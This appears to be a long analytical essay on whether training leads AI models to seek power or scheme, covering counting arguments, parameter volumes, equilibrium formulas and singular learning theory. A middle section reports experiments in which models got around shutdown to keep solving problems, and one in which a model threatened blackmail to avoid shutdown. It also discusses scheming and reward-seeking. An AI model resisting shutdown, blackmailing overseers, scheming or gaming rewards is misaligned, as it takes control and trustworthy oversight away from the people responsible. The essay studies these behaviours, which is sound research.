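The best case for expecting power-seeking starts from how developers train their systems, and it doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. Suppose developers reward a model for completing long projects with many unforeseen obstacles. A separate habit for each situation wouldn't be enough, so training would favor a model that plans toward results. If the model came to pursue those results beyond its assigned tasks, it would have an open-ended goal, and shutdown would rule out most of the outcomes that the goal distinguishes between.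 The conditions of the theorems would then hold fairly well for the model's internal planning, where Turner still thinks the theorems are informative.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects incentives for power to show in the behavior of systems that plan strategically toward problematic objectives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), whose lead author was Ngo, adds a reason why training might not remove such goals. A model with a bad goal could behave well in training because it expected a penalty otherwise. It would then earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. So Ngo did not consider power-seeking unlikely, despite objecting to the theorems about optimal policies.

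Training could also favor goals that are closely tied to the model's continued operation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model might come to want high reward, reinforcement of each of its actions, or deployment for its own sake. A model that wanted deployment would have an obvious reason to avoid permanent shutdown, and this argument doesn't depend on counting how many possible goals favor avoiding it.

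Some evidence suggests that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior more widely. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. After training, it also behaved more selfishly in other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Selfishness in such games is very different from seeking power over people, but the experiment makes it more plausible that a trait can spread beyond the tasks that produced it.

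Training can also make systems less likely to seek power. Carlsmith allows that this may not be very hard if developers try, since human evolution involved no such effort. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference about how long they ran, by rewarding them for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The agents learned this and still collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad points out the drawback that such an agent often picks a short run when a longer one would let it collect many more coins.

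The defenders' case is reasonable, but its least certain part is the claim that training produces open-ended goals. If it does, we can see without a theorem that survival would be useful. The theorems mainly add that this usefulness doesn't depend on the details of the goal. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about how much caution is sensible, but it doesn't help estimate the chance.

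### Tests of shutdown resistance

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials to test whether thirteen language models would resist shutdown. The models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered more problems.

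According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent. The instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules. Schlatter and colleagues found that, with some wordings and placements, some models interfered up to 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

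Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar setup to learn why models resist shutdown. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions and measured how often the model complied immediately.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
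| The user says that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and developers will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is complete | 100% |

This measure is strict, since much of what it counted as failure in the first condition was an attempt to hand in answers early or save work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The researchers warn that resistance could return in a different environment. The clearer instructions that Schlatter's group had written also worked less well than the researchers' own.

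Developers have since replaced all of these models. Some other tests found more worrying behavior. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found such behavior in models from several developers but had not seen it in actual use of Claude. Fortune also reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 cases, or about 0.4 percent, in which a system acted against the user's intentions, deceptively or covertly, though most such acts need not involve power.

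### Why the models resisted

A model with lasting goals of its own should resist shutdown both before and after finishing a task, and it should resist harder if developers plan to wipe it. Gemini did neither, and resisted only while shutdown would keep it from finishing its work and its instructions left some doubt about whether finishing or allowing shutdown mattered more.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's report argued that this is still instrumental convergence, because the model's reasoning identifies shutdown as an obstacle to its task and the model complies only because it gives explicit instructions more weight. Another participant replied that such reasoning about one task is no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation. The experiments fit Omohundro's observation that a system can't finish a task after someone switches it off. But they don't test the claim about most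 reward functions, which predicts behavior without knowing the goal, because the researchers had given the models the task themselves.

A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier report on the same experiments, suggested another explanation, that the models behave as if they were still in training and a checking program were about to grade them. ScienceAlert reports that the engineers who ran the experiments also suspect a drive to complete the task rather than a will to survive. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply at once, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The share was 89 percent among failures that followed an advance instruction.

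The experiments so far don't show whether a model resists shutdown because it plans to get the task done or because training gave it a habit of carrying on to the end. Researchers could test this by telling the model that another copy will finish the problems after the shutdown. A model that resists only to get the problems solved would then have no reason to do so, while one with the habit might resist anyway.

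Imitation is a third possibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model's values come mostly from the people whose writing it learned from, and that intelligent systems do better with many values than with one overriding goal. That writing includes many stories in which someone under threat fights back, and the blackmail test resembles one, with a threatened machine and a convenient secret. If imitation is the cause, blackmail should become rarer when researchers keep the threat but make the scene less like a story. Imitation explains the math experiments less well. Telling a model that its developers will wipe and replace it also sounds like the start of such a story, yet Gemini complied every time.

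The differences between models are also hard to explain with the theorems. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 had the same problems to solve and the same reason to stay on, but after the same instruction they resisted shutdown at rates of 0, 2 and 72 percent, respectively. The theorems depend on the structure of the environment and the set of possible goals, which were the same for all three models. Their developers had trained them differently, so training is the more likely source of the difference.

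## Counting possible goals

Another argument is that many different goals could lead a model to score well in training, so if most of them are harmful, training seems likely to produce a harmful one. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the most careful version. It uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training as a way to gain power later.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. A model could score well because it values those coins, because it values something that nearly always comes with them, or because it values the reward itself. These goals are fairly specific. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as scoring well now would help it get what it wants later. So more of the high-scoring goals belong to schemers, and other things being equal, training should select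 a schemer. In *Summing up Scheming AIs (Section 5)*, Carlsmith judges that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument.

But Carlsmith does not accept the argument as it stands. The "strict" version assumes that training is equally likely to select any goal on the list. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat by counting restaurants. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the count won't help much. Training may likewise favor one class of models over another.

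Training can easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemer-like goals in some cases. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This works only if training favors non-schemers, but it shows that the number of schemer-like goals isn't enough to predict whether training will produce a schemer.

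Carlsmith is persuaded instead by what he calls the "hazy" argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this reasoning unprincipled, and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because people around him discuss it so much. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent, whereas the strict argument with a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would have given practically 100 percent. His estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and learns by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

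A cruder version counts all possible minds, whether or not they would do well in training. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, collects examples from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from writing associated with the institute. According to one passage, if a mind can be described in a million bits, then any claim that at least one such mind has a given property has 2^(1,000,000) chances to be true. That is a reason to think dangerous minds are possible, but it isn't evidence of how likely anyone is to build one. Another passage calls an advanced AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This is a claim about probability, so it needs support from facts about training.

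Gyges compares arguments that count possible goals to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. That claim treats each protein as a fresh random draw, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye, for example, are about 96 percent alike. AI developers also build on earlier systems and on data that people produced. This is a good reply to arguments that treat an AI's goals as a random draw, though a series of small changes can still lead to bad goals.

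### Why counting works for a gas

Physicists rely on counts just as lopsided as Carlsmith's. If 100 molecules move freely in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is one in 2¹⁰⁰. But physicists have reasons beyond the count to trust this number.

Counting possible states works for molecules partly because, by Liouville's theorem, their motion preserves the volume of any set of possible states, so the states cannot all crowd into a small part of the space. Friction removes this guarantee. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down from almost any start, so counting the angles at which it could hang would not predict where it comes to rest.

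Each molecule in ordinary air also collides with others billions of times a second. These collisions mix the states, so the gas soon behaves like a typical sample of the arrangements available to it. Mathematicians have proved this only for simplified models, but experiments support it.

A gas takes more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume. For a gas of single atoms, counting the ways to share out the energy predicts a ratio of 5/3 between the two amounts, and measurements on argon and mercury vapor agree. For molecules of two atoms that can also vibrate, the same method predicts 9/7, or about 1.29, but the measured value for air is about 1.40. Physicists had counted possibilities that quantum mechanics rules out, since the vibrations can't take up energy in small amounts. They could find the mistake because the count predicted a number they could test.

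Arguments that count possible goals lack all of this support. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is poorly defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure, and nobody has agreed on one. Training behaves more like friction than like a gas, because it can shrink the range of possible states. If each step moves a parameter 10 percent closer to its best value, then after 100 steps a range of starting values shrinks to about 0.003 percent of its original width.

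Ordinary training does not visit each setting of a model's parameters as often as its error and starting probability warrant. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) discusses a method that adds random noise to training and would achieve this in principle, but it would take unrealistically long. Checking a count of goals would be even harder, because researchers would have to train many models and then identify the goal of each one.

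### Bertrand's paradox

Without an agreed measure, the same question can have several answers. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. (A chord is a straight line between two points on the rim.) One can choose the chord in at least three ways:

- Pick two random points on the rim. If one corner of the triangle sits at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point lies between the other two corners. That stretch is a third of the rim, so the probability is 1/3.
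- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer than a side when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies within half a radius of the center. That region has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

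Each method of picking a random chord spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) concludes that a "random" chord has no meaning until someone describes the process that picks it, and argues that the same is true of an AI system's goals.

In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that symmetry leaves only one answer, because Bertrand did not mention the circle's size, position or orientation and the answer should not depend on them. If orientation makes no difference, the density of midpoints depends only on their distance r from the center. If size makes no difference, the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive number q, and the probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Position makes no difference only if q = 1, which gives 1/2. Picking midpoints evenly over the area corresponds to q = 2, and picking points on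 the rim fails the condition on size. Jaynes and a colleague also threw broom straws at a circle on the floor, and the results of 128 throws fitted the prediction well.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected in 2007 that Jaynes had replaced Bertrand's question with a narrower one. In 2015 the physicist Alon Drory showed that the same symmetries can yield any of the three answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being chosen. Someone who spins a pointer twice to pick points on the rim will get a long chord a third of the time, regardless of how often thrown straws produce one. Jaynes's method is useful when one knows enough about a process to say which changes would not affect it.

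To apply an argument from physics to AI goals, we would need to know which changes make no difference to training. The reward swaps used in the power-seeking theorems don't qualify, though they are a natural candidate, because a developer who rewards refusals will get a different model from one who rewards answers.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the strict argument to whether neural networks overfit, a question whose answer researchers already know. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function from inputs to outputs. A network that overfits matches its training examples but can give any answers to new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, so by the same reasoning, networks should nearly always overfit.

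One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of possible functions from problems to answers has about 430 million digits. Requiring the right answers to 992 training problems removes only about 4,300 of those digits. Of the remaining functions, roughly one in 10^(185,000,000) gets even half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems.

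Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. They "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks had nearly perfect accuracy in training but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 percent, even in a region full of poisoned ones.

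The parody refutes any argument that infers what training will produce from the number of functions alone. Belrose and Pope go further. They reject giving unknown possibilities equal probability at all, and suggest that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. An estimate that low needs separate evidence that training works against schemers. They offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

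Developers notice overfitting because an overfitted network gives wrong answers to new test problems, but a schemer would answer those problems correctly to look good. A commenter on the essay points out that nearly any goal is then compatible with everything the model did in training. The success of networks on ordinary tests is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

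Belrose and Pope also dispute the strict argument's assumption that a model has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. They think a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people describe the result as a goal afterward. If so, training doesn't pick from a list of goals. It is an open question how far this holds for systems that plan over long projects, and much of the disagreement about scheming depends on the answer.

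### Programs and parameters

Defenders of counting, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, or settings of a network's parameters, because many more of these produce a given simple function than a given complicated one.

Suppose a program is a file of 100 bits. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the computer ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ different files contain the rule. A table of memorized answers takes 40 bits for the training problems and 20 for arbitrary answers to new problems, which leaves 40 unused. There are therefore 2²⁰ different tables, each contained in 2⁴⁰ files, for a total of 2⁶⁰ files. Although there are about a million tables and only one rule, the rule appears in about a million times as many files as all the tables combined. A prediction based on the number of files is therefore that the program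 will generalize, which is correct.

This justifies counting, but it doesn't yet establish the conclusion about scheming. Suppose a helpful model needs 20 bits to specify its goal, while a schemer can leave those bits to chance because almost any goal will do. If the schemer also needs 30 bits of extra machinery to plan its deception, helpful models outnumber schemers by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. If it needs only 10 extra bits, schemers outnumber helpful models by the same ratio. Nobody knows the real numbers. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

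Neural networks have parameters instead of program files, and a single artificial neuron is enough to show how counting these differs from counting functions. Let the neuron output the sign of

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs and each weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. On the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the outputs are the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. One can imagine eight functions from these inputs to a plus or a minus.

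| Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Weights that produce it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Both positive | 1/4 |
| − | − | − | Both negative | 1/4 |
| + | − | + | w₁ positive and larger in size | 1/8 |
| + | − | − | w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| − | + | + | w₂ positive and larger in size | 1/8 |
| − | + | − | w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
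| + | + | − | None | 0 |
| − | − | + | None | 0 |

Suppose training teaches the neuron to output a plus on (1,0) and on (0,1). Two of the eight functions fit, so counting functions gives a plus on (1,1) a probability of 1/2. Counting weights gives the correct probability, which is 1.

If training instead teaches a plus on (1,0) and a minus on (0,1), half of the weights that fit give a plus on (1,1) and half give a minus. This split depends on the measure. If w₁ could range from −2 to 2, the probability of a plus would be 3/4. A real network has at least a natural measure, which is the distribution from which developers draw its starting parameters.

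The measure need not match how often training produces each result, though. Suppose the range is the original one and (1,0) appears three times as often as (0,1) in the training data. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, then raises w₁ faster than it lowers w₂. With a standard measure of error and enough training, w₁ + w₂ becomes positive from any starting point. Training therefore never ends with weights that give a minus on (1,1), even though half of the weights that fit the examples do.

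### Measuring the volume

Scherlis and Belrose have tried to measure how much of a real network's parameter space produces a given behavior. They start from a trained network and change its parameters in a random direction until its outputs differ noticeably. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the region where behavior stays nearly the same.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution would land in this region about once in 10^(360,000,000) attempts. Training reaches the region anyway, so a tiny volume does not by itself keep training from reaching a region. The relative volumes of rival networks could still matter.

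These estimates are very uncertain. With n parameters, volume grows as the nth power of distance, so for Pythia a region 1 percent wider in every direction has about 10^(134,000) times the volume. Scherlis and Belrose improved on an earlier method that typically gave volumes millions of orders of magnitude too small, but they do not know how accurate their own figures are. They found that a poisoned image classifier occupied less volume than an ordinary one, as one would expect if training favors large volumes.

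In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data. They measured each network's volume, meaning how far its parameters could change before its error on a small set of images rose. Networks trained on that set alone had the largest volumes and generalized very badly. Networks trained on much more data also fitted the small set and generalized far better, but had much smaller volumes. Volume therefore correctly predicted which kind of network training on the small set would find, although that kind generalized worse. The pattern failed on two other tasks, separating points on interlocking spirals and doing arithmetic with remainders, where training found networks with smaller volumes than some alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of the same kind might together have more volume than one large region,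 which measuring the volume around single networks would miss.

A more direct test compares training with random choice. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, restricting each weight to +1 or −1 so that the possible settings could be counted. The smallest network had about 76,000 weights and therefore 2^(76,000) possible settings. To estimate how many settings had each level of accuracy, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting states that are too numerous to list. The table gives the accuracy on new images for a typical setting that fits every training image and for the same network after gradient descent.

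| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

A random function that fitted the training images would get about 10 percent of new images right, since there are ten digits. With 600 images, counting parameters therefore predicts most of the accuracy that training achieves, while counting functions predicts almost none. The remaining 13.5 points come from gradient descent itself. This gap generally shrank as the data grew, but for a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are small and differ from typical ones, whose weights vary continuously.

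These experiments measure accuracy on images. A similar estimate for scheming would be much harder, because researchers would have to distinguish schemers from non-schemers that do equally well in training and estimate the total volume of each. Singular learning theory, which studies how such volumes shrink as the permitted error falls, might eventually help.

Volume would still be only part of a prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines how far a pattern of thought leads to behavior that causes training to select it with how probable the pattern was to begin with. A commenter on the post objects to a remark that there are "vastly more schemers" than models that seek reward or something close to it, arguing that a count is not a valid argument until someone connects it to what neural networks tend to learn.

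### Weak evidence or none

In an exchange about *Counting arguments in AI safety* that began in May 2026, the author and a commenter debated how much weight a count deserves when nobody knows the right measure. The commenter argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space, unless somebody builds friendliness into the measure. The author replied that this counts measures instead of goals, and that it would be better to reason directly about which measure is right.

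The commenter agreed that one should do that, but answered that a count is still evidence in the meantime, just as a growing mole is more worrying than a stable one even before a doctor has examined it. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counts provide some evidence, but thought they deserve less weight the further they are from how developers train systems. In the same reply, the author said that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces systems that do not kill people.

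By the end, the two disagreed less than they had first appeared to. The commenter gave illustrative numbers in which a random superintelligent network has practically no chance of being friendly, pretraining raises the chance to about 20 percent, and further training raises it to perhaps 50 percent. In this account, too, predicting whether a network will be friendly depends almost entirely on finding out what training does.

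A count is worth something if there is some chance that training selects goals roughly as the count assumes. Suppose someone puts that chance at 10 percent, thinks scheming would then be almost certain, and otherwise gives it a probability of 5 percent. The overall probability is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5 percent.

If this person lowers the 10 percent to 1 percent because of experiments on how networks generalize, the total falls to about 6 percent. The size of the count hardly affects the total in either case. Both totals would be almost exactly the same with a thousand schemer-like goals for every other goal instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

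## Equilibrium in training

Counting possible goals leaves out how training selects among them. If a system settles into equilibrium, physicists can work out where it ends up without following every step. In theory, this shortcut is exact for one common kind of training.

### The penalized optimum

When developers penalize an assistant for departing from an earlier version of itself, the reference model, the best policy has the Boltzmann form already given. A short proof shows why. The aim is to maximize

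average reward − β KL[π || π₀],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Define another policy by

π*(answer) = π₀(answer) exp(r/β) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r gives r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z. With that in place of r, the quantity to maximize becomes

β ln Z − β KL[π || π*].

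The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1, and that the reward is 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer has a weight of 0.9 and the right one has a weight of 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, so the right answer has a probability of about 45 percent. With β = 0.1, its probability is 99.96 percent.

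The result follows algebraically from the objective for any rewards and any reference model, so it doesn't depend on the analogy with physics, in which −r is the energy and β is the temperature. Suppose a flawed checker gives a flattering answer 0.2 more reward than an honest answer that is equally probable under the reference model. After training reaches equilibrium, the flattering answer is 7.4 times as probable as the honest one at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as probable at β = 0.02. An answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, however high its reward.

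An entropy bonus is a special case in which the developers maximize average reward + βH, where H is the entropy of the policy. For N possible answers, the policy's KL divergence from a uniform policy, which gives every answer equal probability, is ln N − H, so the bonus has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the uniform policy. The table compares the two for the example above.

| β | Right answer with the penalty | Right answer with the entropy bonus |
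|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

The bonus looks better here only because there are two answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. At β = 0.1, a good answer with a reward of 1 is about 22,000 times as probable as a gibberish answer with a reward of 0. Even with a billion good answers, practically all of the probability would go to gibberish. A reference model prevents this because it gives gibberish almost no probability.

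### Prompts outside training

The formula applies only to training prompts, so two networks can match π* on all of them and still answer a new one differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognize the hospital that took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. A program that examined the lungs could have given the same answers on X-rays from the same hospitals.

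Motives raise the same problem, because different motives that lead to the same answers reach the same optimum. According to Redwood Research, seeking reward is only one of a family of simple motives that fit training equally well, and there is no particular reason to expect it to develop rather than the others. Aligned motives can fit nearly as well, with help from techniques such as inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a behavior they would normally discourage is acceptable there.

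In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features of these environments drove what the agents pursued. The formula for π* includes rewards and reference probabilities but not salience, so an equilibrium calculation could not have predicted this result.

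### Whether training gets to the optimum

A finite training run can produce results that look like an equilibrium but are not one. Suppose there is no penalty and each step multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.01r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example with two answers, the right one has a probability of 45 percent after 200 steps and 99.96 percent after 1,000. These are exactly the optimal values under a penalty with β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, but the policy is still moving toward 100 percent. A model's answers can therefore fit the Boltzmann formula even if its training has not reached equilibrium.

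Some developers leave out the penalty when they train models to reason, as Yu and colleagues did with their 2025 method, DAPO. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers, and how close the model gets to it depends on when the developers stop training.

Real updates also don't simply multiply probabilities by exp(0.01r). A common method clips them, which means the training program stops pushing an answer up once it is 20 percent more probable than it was when the model produced the current batch of answers. An answer with a probability of 1 percent then needs at least about 22 batches to reach 50 percent, while one that starts at 90 percent never reaches the limit. Rare answers have a further disadvantage because training can only reward answers that the model gives. If the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, an answer with a probability of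 0.1 percent appears for about 1.6 percent of prompts.

Early luck can have lasting effects. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, the solution a simple learner reaches can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. Strategies that earn reward early become more common, so the learner practises them more.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case. A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and was trained with that rating as the reward. Before training, it had always identified itself correctly as Qwen3.5. Zhong ran the training 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order and one of two wordings of the rating request. The resulting models all differed somewhat from one another. One talked like a party loyalist,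 another produced hyphenated word salad, and a third praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10".

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and it probably exaggerates how much luck matters in ordinary training. The model's ratings changed as the model did, so the reward never stayed constant long enough for the formula to apply. An outside checker that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would push all 60 runs in the same direction, at least on the questions it checks.

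### Gradient noise

Pretraining has no formula like the one for π*, but random noise might produce a different kind of equilibrium. The training program computes each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the step noisy. If this noise acted like the thermal motion of molecules at a fixed temperature T, a long run would visit each setting of the parameters with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the loss measures the network's errors. One could then predict the outcome of training from the loss alone.

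The Boltzmann formula holds only if the jostling is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Suppose the loss is the same all along a line, but random steps are twice as long in the left half as in the right. A parameter on this line leaves the left half more quickly, and over a long run it spends about 80 percent of its time in the right half, whereas the formula gives 50 percent.

In 2017 Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto measured the noise in training real networks and found it concentrated in a small share of the possible directions, in some cases about 1 percent. They proved that training with such noise minimizes a free energy, but the energy term is generally not the loss that the developers chose. They also found that the parameters tend to move around closed loops, so the network can be in a steady state without being in equilibrium.

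Later research has added detail without restoring the simple formula. Kunin and colleagues found in 2021 that networks keep moving through parameter space long after their performance levels off. Sadrtdinov and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks too small to fit their data behave as if they minimize a free energy, with a temperature that rises with the size of the training steps. In networks large enough to fit the data completely, the effective temperature dropped to zero when the steps were small, and training minimized the loss alone.

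Developers usually shrink the training steps toward zero as a run ends. This stops the parameters wherever they are, much as rapid cooling solidifies molten glass before its atoms can settle into their lowest-energy arrangement. Anyone basing a prediction on equilibrium would have to show that the network reached equilibrium before the steps became too small.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also uses a free energy. It describes an ideal learner that reasons by Bayes' theorem, starting with a probability for every setting of a network's parameters. After n samples, the learner has multiplied the weight of each setting by exp(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss per sample.

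Consider a group of similar settings, the best of which has loss L. Settings whose loss is higher by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight, and the volume of the remaining ones shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ) as data accumulates. The group's total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this is the free energy,

F = nL + λ log n.

The group with the lowest F is the most probable. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. If the loss depends on a single parameter w, is lowest at w = 0 and rises as w², the range of w that keeps the loss within 1/10,000 of its minimum is 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴ instead, the range is 0.2 wide and λ is 1/4. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

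The first term in F favors accurate solutions and the second favors simple ones, in the sense that they leave the parameters more freedom. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. They have the same free energy when

0.01n = 40 log n,

which happens near n = 43,000.

| Samples | F of the simple solution | F of the complicated solution | Odds |
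|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192.1 | 1,460.5 | Overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 42,000 | 4,726.5 | 4,732.3 | About 340 to 1 for the simple one |
| 44,000 | 4,946.9 | 4,934.6 | About 220,000 to 1 for the complicated one |
| 100,000 | 11,115.1 | 10,575.6 | Overwhelmingly for the complicated one |

If the simple solution were "give answers that raters like" and the complicated one "give answers that are true", the ideal learner would prefer the simple one until it had seen enough cases where the two differ. But if both solutions scored equally well in training, more data of the same kind would only strengthen that preference. The odds in favor of the simple solution would be n, the number of samples, raised to the difference in λ. With a million samples and a difference of 2, they would be 10¹² to 1.

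This is a better argument than counting goals, because λ is a property of the network that researchers can estimate. Urdshals and colleagues did so in 2025 for the Pythia family of language models and found that the estimates closely tracked how much they could compress a network. That is good evidence that λ measures a network's complexity, but it doesn't show whether training tends to find solutions with a low λ, since gradient descent does not sample from the ideal learner's distribution. Estimates of parameter volume have the same problem. Nobody has calculated λ for an honest model and for a deceptive one that does equally well in training.

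### Phase transitions

The ideal learner switches from one solution to the other between 42,000 and 44,000 samples. Physicists call such a change in matter, such as water boiling, a phase transition, and researchers have reported similar jumps in training. If a model's goals could change this way, testing it shortly before the jump would give false reassurance.

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated λ throughout the training of a small language model. Training fell into distinct periods, and changes in λ coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behavior. However, these periods are stages of training, whereas n in the formula for F is the amount of data an ideal learner has seen. A model can also change abruptly during gradient descent because it moves from a nearly flat region of the loss to a steep one, even if the better solution had the lower free energy all along.

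Other researchers have looked for abrupt changes in alignment itself. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that this change came with an abrupt shift inside the model, which they called a phase transition. Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, compared the model's answers at different stages of training and found that its behavior changed later than the peak in the size of the training updates had suggested.

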